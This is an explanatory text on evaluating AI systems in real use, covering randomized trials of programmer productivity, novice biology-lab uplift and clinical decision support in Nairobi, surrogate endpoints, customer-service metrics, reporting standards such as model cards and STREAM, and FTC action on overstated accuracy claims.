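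A hold-out group also relies on random assignment, but the comparison continues after launch. It takes little effort, since the company only has to withhold the product from a few people, and evaluators can use it to measure each new version. Withholding it becomes hard to justify once the product clearly helps people.

Suppose the hospital gives the assistant to its surgical wards in March and its medical wards in September. Between spring and summer, medication-related returns fall from 4% to 3% on the surgical wards and from 4% to 3.4% on the medical wards. The estimated effect of the assistant is the difference between the two declines, 0.4 percentage points. This estimate excludes the effect of the two pharmacists the hospital hired if they helped both sets of wards equally, but includes it if they worked only in surgery.

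Matching is often the only option when a system is already in use everywhere and anyone can adopt it. The hospital could compare patients whose doctors used the assistant with patients of the same age and with the same illnesses whose doctors didn't. But if doctors write the difficult letters by hand, the assistant will look better than it is, and matching on age and diagnosis can't account for how difficult the doctor expected each letter to be.

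### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known example of a randomized trial contradicting both logs and users' beliefs. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who listed 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

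Willison suspected a steep learning curve, since 56% of the programmers had never used Cursor, the main tool in the trial. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools. He added that long experience with AI could make people worse at working without it, which would raise the measured speedup even if AI were no better, so the right baseline is unclear. Rush thought at least five factors had probably contributed, including the programmers' close knowledge of their code and the size of the projects, which averaged more than a million lines.

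The trial covered a particular group of programmers using early-2025 tools on large projects they knew well. METR (2025) worried that readers would take it as evidence that AI tools weren't useful in general. The trial is now out of date as a measurement of AI's effect on programmers. Its finding about self-reports has held up better, because nobody has shown that people have since become good at judging how much time a tool saves them.

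METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the data had become unreliable. More programmers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Some programmers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

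One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours either way, and the tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the programmer leaves out the tenth task, the trial would measure no time savings.

The missing people and tasks therefore probably make AI look less useful than it is. In METR's raw estimates, AI cut task time by 18% for the returning programmers (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its own data as very weak evidence of how much. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objected to posts that presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

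The argument about bias depends on programmers knowing which tasks AI will help with. The 2025 trial is a reason to doubt their judgement, but there is some evidence that they do know. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Programmers seem to be better at ranking tasks by how much AI will help than at estimating the size of the gain.

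METR hasn't replaced the trial with a better one. Its *Notes*, a list of informal research posts that runs to November 2026, contains no later productivity trial. In the spring, METR (2026) instead surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR prefers the value question because people often use a new tool for jobs that would have been slow by hand and weren't very important.

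Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to infer how much coding agents increased researchers' effective output from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that the agents more than doubled it, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Colleagues at METR disagree with him, and a count of merged lines can't show whether the new code meets that condition.

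### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers also use trials to test safety claims. By 2025, language models were outscoring virologists on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, which raised the concern that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether the models help novices do laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

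Participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals without instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model. The pre-registered outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

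Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models gave no detectable advantage, but the trial was too small to rule one out. Even if they had doubled the completion rate to 13%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more than half the time.

Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at partial progress. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical analysis, which they chose after the results were in. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with models, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the pre-registered result because of when they chose the analysis, but it uses much more of the data.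 The best guess is a modest benefit, and a large one on this kind of task is unlikely.

Evaluators would have learned little of this from the usage logs. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and the number of tokens they used per session didn't significantly predict who succeeded at growing cells, though that estimate is also imprecise and a link may exist. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner, which would have counted as a success on a dashboard that measured time to first request. But they asked for the correct materials about as often as everyone else, partly because the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

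Over the study, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with one became less convinced that it had helped.

### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it detects no problems, yellow for advice the clinician can ignore, and red for a warning the clinician has to acknowledge.

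Researchers from Penda and OpenAI studied the tool across 39,849 visits in early 2025 (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Independent doctors who reviewed the visit notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

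*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of an almost identical tool. The trial included 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned the clinics' 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The researchers randomized clinicians instead of patients because clinicians who learned from the tool would also apply what they learned to patients they treated without it. The earlier study had shown such learning, as the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool.

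Randomizing clinicians instead of patients makes a trial less precise, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With *m* patients per clinician and a correlation ρ between their results, the trial is as precise as one with 1/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) as many independent patients. Penda's clinicians saw about 94 patients each. If ρ were just 0.01, the 9,691 patients would have been equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones.

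The notes improved again. Experts were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the pre-specified outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 102 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 (2.0%) without.

Michigan Public (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. The tool group had slightly more failures, but the 23% comes from an estimate that adjusts for the clinic and the clinician. The adjustment matters because one clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and only 9% of those without. If that clinic's patients were sicker, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was. After adjustment, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial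 is compatible with a worthwhile benefit or with none.

The researchers also lost track of 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other. Those are small shares of the total, but the whole trial had only 196 failures, so the 32 extra missing patients in the tool group could have changed the result if many of them had done badly.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They found no sign that the tool caused harm but caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Michigan Public quotes one of them, Bilal Mateen, saying that failures are "just too rare in primary care", and reports that a trial would need about 139,000 people. The standard formula gives a similar figure of about 146,000 independent patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%.

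Several things could explain why better notes did not lead to clearly better health. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the 1,000 red warnings that experts reviewed, although the experts considered 92% of the warnings safe and appropriate. Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. Finally, the experts were judging what clinicians wrote down, and a tool that prompts people to complete their records can improve the notes more than the care.

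### When a proxy can replace the outcome

When measuring the real outcome takes 139,000 patients, evaluators may settle for the quality of the notes. Medical researchers call this substitute a surrogate endpoint, a type of proxy outcome, and have had decades to learn when it can be trusted.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice defined a surrogate as valid if a test for whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, people check that the treatment changes the surrogate, that the treatment changes the true outcome, that the surrogate predicts the true outcome, and that once you know a patient's surrogate, knowing their treatment adds no information about the outcome. The fourth condition is written P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. It requires the whole effect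 of the treatment to pass through the surrogate.

A famous failure came to light the same year. Doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that certain drugs suppressed those heartbeats, so many prescribed the drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly gave patients either a drug already shown to suppress their extra heartbeats or a placebo. In the full results, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

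The drugs had reduced extra heartbeats, and extra heartbeats did predict death. But the surrogate failed the last of Prentice's conditions, because the drugs also affected the heart in ways that the count of extra heartbeats didn't capture.

That condition is also the hardest to check, because failing to find a leftover effect doesn't prove there is none. Another condition is that the treatment changes the true outcome, so evaluators have to measure the true outcome at least once before the surrogate can replace it.

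**Time saved, estimated from transcripts.** Coding agents keep a full record of each session, so a company can ask a language model to read the record and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff. GPT-5 estimated the time an experienced engineer would have needed, ignoring failed and abandoned work. Dividing that estimate by the time each person actually spent gave savings factors from about 1.5 to 13.

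METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too high. But even perfect estimates would fail Prentice's last condition, because the same number of hours saved can correspond to work of very different value. In one person's checked sample, work they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. Suppose eight hours with an agent produced what would have taken 32 hours by hand, a factor of 4. If 47% of that work was worthless, the useful part would have taken about 17 hours by hand, and the factor falls to about 2.1. If the extra work had some value, the factor is between 2.1 and 4.

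People also spend part of the day on work that AI doesn't speed up, so their overall gain is usually even smaller. METR therefore treats the factor as a "soft upper bound" on productivity. Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to its estimates for engineers working on OpenAI's Codex, who would have built less or built differently without AI.

An upper bound is still useful. If the transcripts imply that a team is at most 1.5 times as productive, a manager who claims a factor of ten is almost certainly wrong. Nobody has yet compared the transcript estimate with the result of a trial on the same people, though METR suggests this as a next step.

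**"Resolved" conversations.** Companies that sell AI assistants for customer service often charge for each conversation the assistant resolves. Intercom has counted a conversation with its assistant, Fin, as resolved if the customer confirms the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Zendesk, a competitor, has added a check in which a language model reads the conversation after the messages stop.

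A customer who leaves without asking for more help may have got what they wanted, or may have given up, phoned instead or moved to another company. Two assistants could have the same resolution rate, one because it solves problems and the other because it hides the button for reaching a person. Among customers counted as resolved, you could then predict much better whether a customer's problem was solved if you knew which assistant they used, so the resolution rate fails Prentice's last condition.

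A model can read the transcript to help catch wrong answers, but the transcript doesn't show whether the refund arrived. A better proxy would be whether the customer contacted the company again about the same problem within two weeks, by any channel. The company could test that proxy by phoning a random sample of customers and asking whether their problem was solved.

### The cost of one more solved problem

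Suppose a shop's assistant handles 1,000 conversations and closes 700 of them. In 150 of those 700, the customer comes back with the same problem, so the assistant has solved 550. The help page the shop used before would have solved 450 of the same 1,000 problems, so the assistant solved 100 more.

If the vendor charges $1 for each closed conversation, the shop pays $700, or $7 for each additional solved problem. If staff would otherwise have dealt with each of those 100 problems at a cost of $6, the shop saved $600 and lost $100 overall. The vendor could still claim to have saved the shop $4,200 by counting all 700 closed conversations. If staff cost $10 a problem, the shop would have gained $300.

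The $7 figure depends on how many problems the help page would have solved. If the page would have solved 500, the figure doubles to $14. If it would have solved 560, the assistant solved fewer problems than the page it replaced would have. The shop needs a hold-out group to estimate the 450, because that is the one figure it can't get from the assistant's logs.

The shop needs a fairly large comparison group. With 1,000 customers in each group, if 55% solve their problem with the assistant and 45% with the help page, the difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 5.6 to 14.4 points. The cost per additional solved problem is then between about $5 and $12. If the shop keeps only 100 customers on the help page, the interval runs from slightly below zero to about 20 points, and the shop can't tell whether the assistant helps.

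Charging per closed case is better for the shop than charging per token, because the vendor pays for long, failed conversations. But it also gives the vendor a reason to close cases carelessly, as Goodhart's law would predict. If the contract refunded the fee whenever a customer came back, the shop would pay $550, or $5.50 per additional solved problem, and the vendor would lose money on careless closures.

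The same arithmetic works for the Nairobi trial. Agweyu and colleagues put the model's cost at 4 cents a patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. Their best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000, which works out to $8 per failure avoided. That would be cheap even if installation and training multiplied the cost several times. But the interval runs from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the tool may not have reduced failures. At this price, a clinic might reasonably go ahead while the question is open, as long as it keeps looking for harm.

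### The objection that trials are too slow

The system a trial tests may be obsolete by the time the results are published. Luca Righetti, who helped run the biology trial, largely concedes this in reflections published by METR (2026). Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

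Righetti thinks the main obstacle to such trials is a shortage of people who can run them well, not money. The trial cost $1.9 million, between his figures for two well-known biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, so testing another model at the same time would have added little. He proposes running trials perhaps twice a year, with quick benchmark tests of each model in between. The trials would show how far the benchmarks can be trusted.

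His proposal works only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after release. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take them back if a trial reveals a danger six months later. Righetti also warns that trials may underestimate what a system can do, because participants are still learning to use it. In the biology trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped.

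Some results from an old trial stay useful. The 6.6% of novices who succeeded with only the internet will remain a useful baseline for later models, and experts had disagreed widely about that number. But baselines do change. If programmers lose the habit of working without AI, as Rush suggested, an old measurement of their unaided speed will no longer describe them.

People don't always use the newest model. Penda ran its tool on GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, and found that speed mattered more than the extra ability of slower reasoning models, because advice has to arrive before the clinician sends the patient to the pharmacy. A trial of the whole service, with the model replaced as better ones appear, would give results that stay relevant longer than those from a trial of one model.

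The objection is strongest where an effect is large and quick to see. If an assistant takes a minute to close tickets that used to take a day, and a sample of customers confirms that their problems were solved, the company doesn't need a year-long study. The objection is weakest where harms appear slowly or fall on somebody else, because quick measures will miss those harms however many models they cover.

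### Three layers of evidence and one missing link

Even a good trial covers only one place, so a manager in another country with different staff has to guess whether the result applies. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes filling that gap through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. The paper divides evidence about AI into three layers, using medicine as a model.

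Abstract knowledge comes from benchmarks, which, like laboratory tests, show what a model can do in principle. Contextual knowledge, like a doctor's case report, describes what happened in one setting, such as a pilot or an audit. Systematic knowledge comes from watching many settings over time, as epidemiologists do. It is meant to show, for example, whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework, and who bears the new risks. Schwartz and Waters think organizations often have the first two but lack the third.

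FRAME plans to measure outcomes with a testing sandbox and a metrics hub. In the sandbox, large panels of people will work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what they did. The software will record whether they used the AI's answer, ignored it, overrode it or went back to their old method. Automated chatbot sessions will run through the same tasks for comparison. The hub will then turn the records into indicators that organizations can compare, such as rework rates and the effort people spend checking output.

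These records show much more than ordinary telemetry, which Schwartz and Waters say can show logins but rarely when people abandon a tool or how its use connects to results. Comparing panels with scripted sessions shows how much of a system's ability is lost when real people use it, but not whether people do better with the system than without it. To find that out, some of the panel would have to do the same tasks unaided. Panels also raise the surrogate problem because they work on stand-in tasks, so evaluators still have to check that rework in the sandbox predicts rework in an office.

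Businesses have a more basic problem connecting their AI bills to their results. In ITPro's *From tokenmaxxing to valuemaxxing*, Mike Fuller of the Tokenomics Foundation divides the problem into two parts. The first, linking spending to workloads by identifying which job used which tokens, is nearly solved. Version 1.5 of FOCUS, a shared format for computing bills, is due in December 2026 and will let companies compare token spending across providers. On the second, linking workloads to outcomes, Fuller says, "The industry is still guessing here." He doubts there will ever be a universal standard, because each business wants a different result.

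A company can link its logs to outcomes without a universal standard by attaching a case number to every request an agent makes, then looking up whether the invoice was paid or the fault repaired. ITPro expects that most companies won't manage this in detail within a year, and suggests they start by identifying which uses are succeeding and which pilots haven't yet shown their value.

Even a complete link between logs and outcomes wouldn't show what would have happened without the AI system. The shop in the example could accurately trace all $700 to its 550 solved problems and report a cost of $1.27 each, but it would still be paying $7 for each problem that the old help page wouldn't have solved.

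## Standards for published descriptions of AI systems

If the shop announces "550 problems solved at $1.27 each" without mentioning its old help page, readers can't work out what each additional solved problem cost.

Developers, customers and researchers publish descriptions of the AI systems they build or use. Readers can check the claims in a description only if its writers explain what they counted and under what conditions.

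### What a reader needs to check a claim

The table lists eleven facts that a description should state, with examples from an invented test of the hospital's discharge assistant.

| Fact | What to state | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The model, its instructions, its settings and the harness | Version 3.2 with the standard instructions |
| Task set | The tasks, and how the testers chose them | 200 adult discharges, drawn at random from 12,000 |
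| Attempts and exclusions | The number of tries per task, and any results the testers dropped | One draft per patient, none dropped |
| Human help | What people did before scoring | None |
| Budget | The money, tokens or time allowed per task | 40 cents a letter |
| Denominator | The total behind each count or percentage | 196 of 200 letters had no medication error |
| Time window | When the testers collected the data | September 1 to 30 |
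| Comparison | What happens without the system | Doctors' own letters: 194 of 200 |
| Failures | What went wrong, and how badly | Four letters, one with a dangerous dose |
| Who measured | Who ran and scored the test, and what they stood to gain | Two hospital pharmacists, not paid by the vendor |
| What is not claimed | Conclusions that readers might wrongly draw | Nothing about children's letters or patients' health |

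A vendor could summarize this test as "98% accurate", which is less impressive beside the 97% that doctors scored on their own. With 200 letters in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points in the doctors' favour to 4 points in the assistant's, so the hospital would have to justify the purchase by the time the assistant saves. One dangerous dose in 200 letters is probably reason enough to check the letters before sending them.

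The denominator needs particular care because a company can often choose among several. Suppose a system makes 100 factual statements and attaches readable evidence to 40 of them, and the evidence fully supports 36. Its support rate is 90% if only the statements with readable evidence count, and 36% if all of them do. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a format for recording the evidence behind AI answers and makes the second figure the main one. If the first were the main one, a system could improve its score by making its evidence inaccessible.

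Smaller claims need fewer of these facts. A hospital that reports buying 1,000 licences in March needs to give only the number and the date. If it reports that the licences saved money, it also needs to give a comparison and the cost of correcting drafts.

### A research agent over 115 days

A description can give most of these facts and still reach a conclusion they don't support. In *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*, Alzahrani (2026) describes an AI agent system he set up for his own work as a physician and researcher at King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah. The system kept notes between sessions, ran scheduled jobs, and could access his files and outside services. He used it for manuscripts, teaching, software and administration from January 31 to May 25, 2026.

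Alzahrani's measurement framework requires every metric to have a numerator, a denominator, a time window and a rule for computing it. He published the rules, so a reader can check each figure against them.

| Reported | What the rule counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Active on 96 of 115 days | Days with at least one surviving log entry from the main agent | That he did useful work with it on those days |
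| 75,671 records | Unique log entries, after removing duplicates | How much work the entries represent |
| 579.7 active hours | Time between log entries, with each gap capped at 30 minutes | Hours that he worked or saved |
| 73.95 million tokens | 627 model responses from May 1 to 25 | Token use over the full 115 days |
| 482 "output-proxy events" | Dated notes that record something as drafted, fixed, checked, published and so on | 482 different finished pieces of work |
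| 889 governance events | Notes about failures, checks, corrections and new rules | Whether the system was safe |
| 10 kinds of work | Categories of files in his workspace | That he used to do fewer kinds |

The activity figures depend heavily on the logging. Alzahrani lists five types of record, which make up 54,036 of the 75,671 records. These include 18,596 tool results but only 2,385 tool calls. Each call normally returns one result, so the logs probably recorded most calls in some other form. Raising the cap on gaps from 30 to 60 minutes adds 94 hours to the active time. Under this rule, a job that ran every half hour all night would also count as a full night's activity.

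Of the 73.95 million tokens, 82.9% were cached and about 1% were output. Alzahrani warns against treating the total as a cost, but he takes the cached share as a sign that the work "increasingly depended on reused context". Showing an increase requires data over time, and he has detailed token data only for the last 25 days. A high cached share is also normal for any agent that works through many steps. In the earlier example of a 50-step coding job, about 96% of the tokens would be cached, even though that agent remembers nothing from previous days.

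The study's closest measure of results is its count of 482 output events. The events come from notes that Alzahrani or the agent wrote, so the agent helped record its own output. His rules exclude pure discussion and repeated entries about the same artifact, but they count materially new versions, so a manuscript with five such versions can count five times. The term "smoke test", meaning a quick check that software runs at all, can mark an output and is also one of his examples of a governance event, so the same check can appear in both totals.

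He warns in his supplement that the 889 governance events "should not be used as a rate until classified". But he reports 9.26 of them per active day in his results section, and cites that rate in his discussion as evidence for his main finding. The events include duplicate messages and broken software releases, so more mistakes by the agent would have made the evidence look stronger.

Two of the ten kinds of work meant to show breadth are subfolders of a single calibration study, and sorting the same files another way would have given nine kinds. Three quarters of the files are teaching materials, and Alzahrani says these may include automatically generated files.

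He reports that the study had no control group, baseline period or list of planned outputs, that he didn't systematically count abandoned or failed work, and that he was the system's user, designer, analyst and beneficiary. He writes that these limits "make causal productivity claims inappropriate". He also reports that the records did not show the agent coming to need less input from him.

Yet his principal finding is that the system "expanded the capacity and scope of academic work". "Expanded" means that the capacity and scope of his work were greater with the system than without it, because of the system. All his supporting figures describe the period with the system. Every one of them could have been the same even if he had written papers, taught and built software at the same pace in 2025.

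At the strength the evidence allows, the finding would read something like this:

One researcher's AI agent system was active on at least 96 of 115 days, and he used it for research, teaching, software and administration. A keyword rule counted 482 entries as completed work in notes that he and the agent wrote, but nobody else has checked those entries. Recorded spending was about $1,961, which excludes his time and has not yet been reconciled with invoices. The study had no comparison period, so it can't show whether he got more done than he would have without the system.

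Alzahrani recommends that future studies report the cost per completed artifact. By his figures, each output event cost about $4. But if each of his 8,059 messages took him a minute and his time is worth $60 an hour, his time cost about four times as much as the system. A description that reports only direct spending can therefore miss most of the cost.

The rewritten finding is still useful because it shows that one person could keep such a system running through four months of varied academic work, and roughly what that involved. Claiming that the 74 million tokens produced nothing would repeat the original's mistake, because the study can't show that either. Alzahrani could have tested the stronger claim by randomly choosing which of his tasks to do with the system, as METR did with programmers' tasks, and asking a colleague to judge the results.

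### Grading claims and reporting failures

A claims ledger can help separate strong claims from weak ones by listing each claim with its evidence and a grade. In *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, Creadore and Woakz (2026) audited the agent system Praxa AI as insiders with access to its private code and database. Their ledger grades each claim as verified, supported, preliminary, hypothesis, not established, or rejected.

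Their audit shows that one test can support several different true statements. In September 2026, a test of whether Praxa selected suitable tools had zero "gating failures", meaning failures that count against the development check. But 27 of its 139 cases had failed, and the check exempted them because the developers already knew about those gaps. The pass rate was 81% overall and 64% without the 63 oldest cases, which all passed. A press release could accurately quote "zero gating failures" or either percentage.

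Another test compared two ways of compacting a long conversation so that the model has less to process. The provider's built-in method cut the input to the next request by 94%, from 10,695 tokens to 600. The saving fell to 47% when the request that triggered the compaction was also counted, and the two requests together took 28% longer than with Praxa's own method. These figures come from a single conversation, and Creadore and Woakz grade the total cost saving as not established.

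A badly labelled number can also make a system look worse than it is, even to a fair-minded critic. One of Praxa's database fields appeared to record how long tool calls took, and its 99th percentile was almost 25 days. The field included the age of requests that users' devices had abandoned, capped at the largest number the field could hold. For completed calls timed by the server, the 99th percentile was 38 seconds.

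Two of the grades, "verified" and "not established", are easy to misread. Creadore and Woakz explain that a calculation can be verified even if nobody has repeated the experiment that supplied its inputs. A reader who sees only the word "verified" might think the saving had been confirmed. They also say that "not established" describes the limits of their audit and doesn't mean that a capability is absent.

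In a ledger like theirs, Alzahrani's 82.9% would be a verified calculation, because the token categories he published add up to his total, and his claim about expanded capacity would be a hypothesis. People usually grade their own claims in a ledger, so the grades can be generous, but a reviewer who disagrees can dispute one row instead of the tone of a whole paper.

Ozturk and Aydiner argue that standards and procurement rules should require developers to publish negative results. When a company reports only successes, a buyer can't tell whether there were no failures or whether the company left them out. Ozturk and Aydiner publish their own negative results, including one for a detector they built to flag AI statements that contradict the evidence. On constructed examples, it caught 88% of contradictions and wrongly flagged 12% of supported statements. On answers from a live system, the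 same kind of check caught 19 of 59 invented answers (32%) and wrongly flagged 34 of 137 sound ones (25%). The two tests used different labels and procedures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a buyer who saw only the first test would have expected much better performance on live answers.

Ozturk and Aydiner say that publishing negative results takes little effort. Writing up a failure is easy if the records exist, but theirs sometimes didn't. They once reported that a larger model answered 8.8% of questions correctly, against 8.0% for a smaller one. The scoring program later turned out to be faulty, because it could find a correct answer of "6" inside a number such as "16". They hadn't kept the models' original answers, so they couldn't score them again. Most of the work of publishing negative results is probably in keeping records of experiments before anyone knows they will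 fail.

A requirement to report failed tests is hard to enforce, since outsiders can't easily tell when one is missing. It would work better if companies had to pre-register their tests, so that readers could check the published results against the list.

### When a usage figure counts as substance

A rubric that rewards detail can give high marks to a description that includes no results. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify statements about AI in 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the UK, grading each statement as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. "We leverage AI to drive innovation and improve operational efficiency" is boilerplate, since it could appear in any company's report. One of the rubric's examples of a substantive statement describes a company that installed Microsoft Copilot on 15,000 desktops, "with 68% weekly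 active usage".

That statement is much more informative than the boilerplate. If it is true, about 10,200 people used Copilot in a typical week. It leaves out whether they worked faster, what the licences cost and whether the company required them to use it. The rubric measures how specific a statement is, which makes sense for Jaworski and Sutton's purpose of tracking where the economy is coming to depend on AI. If Copilot failed, a government would want to know how many people relied on it. An investor who wanted to know whether Copilot paid for itself would need different information.

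The rubric treats safety statements the same way. An example of a substantive risk disclosure is a company's statement that it set aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with European law. That commitment is specific, but a budget measures effort rather than the remaining risk.

Most companies don't meet even this standard when they discuss risk. In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020, but only 4.3% did so substantively. The exact shares are uncertain because the language model's grades depend on fine judgements and only one person labelled the examples used to check the model.

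### Reporting standards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, the oldest of the common formats, in 2019. It was meant to be a short document accompanying a trained model and covering its intended uses, the data used to test it, and its performance for different groups of people. Large AI developers now publish much longer documents, called model cards, system cards or model reports, when they release a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes them as public documentation of a developer's safety testing. None of these labels requires particular content, and the developer normally decides which tests to run and report.

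*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) tries to standardize what reports include about one kind of test, benchmarks of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It grew out of a checklist by Righetti, a co-author who also helped run the laboratory trial with novices. Its criteria cover details that readers need to interpret such a test. A reviewer gives a report 1 point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and nothing for the rest.

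The score measures how well a developer reports its tests, so a dangerous model with excellent documentation can score higher than a harmless one with poor documentation. Totals can also hide important gaps, because a report that fully satisfies half the criteria and ignores the rest gets the same total as one that partly satisfies all of them, even if the first omits how the model performed. STREAM is voluntary and is expected to be revised as the science develops. Researchers have applied it to three model reports from the spring of 2025, written before the standard existed, to find places where more detail would have helped readers.

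Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers a wider range of subjects but only one method, automated benchmark evaluation, in which software runs a model through a fixed set of tasks. NIST released the draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. According to the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that such evaluations can't meet every objective.

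In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. The network is made up of government bodies from ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start, since the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. It also asks them to check automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample, and to record every change they make to the test along the way, the reason for it and its effect on the result. The guidance warns that automating a test can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score.

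The network's document covers little of the evidence that companies usually publish. It excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of whether people do better with a model than without one, and the interpretation of results. A company could follow all of the document's recommendations and still claim that a benchmark score proves its product saves time.

### The law on overclaiming

No general law requires a company to publish all eleven facts in the checklist, but several laws penalize companies for false claims or claims they can't support.

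In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats an advertisement as deceptive if the seller lacked a reasonable basis for a factual claim when making it. How much evidence the seller needs depends on the kind of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. A seller who says "tests prove" a claim must have those tests.

In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate and said developers had built it using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's complaint, the underlying model had been trained to work well only on academic writing. Independent testers found it 53% accurate on general text.

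Guessing would be right about half the time on an even mix of human and AI text. If errors fall equally on both kinds, a tool with 98% accuracy would mislabel the work of 2 of every 100 human writers as AI-generated, and one with 53% accuracy would mislabel the work of 47. In the checklist's terms, the advertisement gave a percentage without its task set. Academic abstracts and blog posts are different tasks, and customers could not tell which one the 98% described.

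Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order in August 2025. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The order doesn't require it to publish its tests, so customers still have to rely on the FTC to check them.

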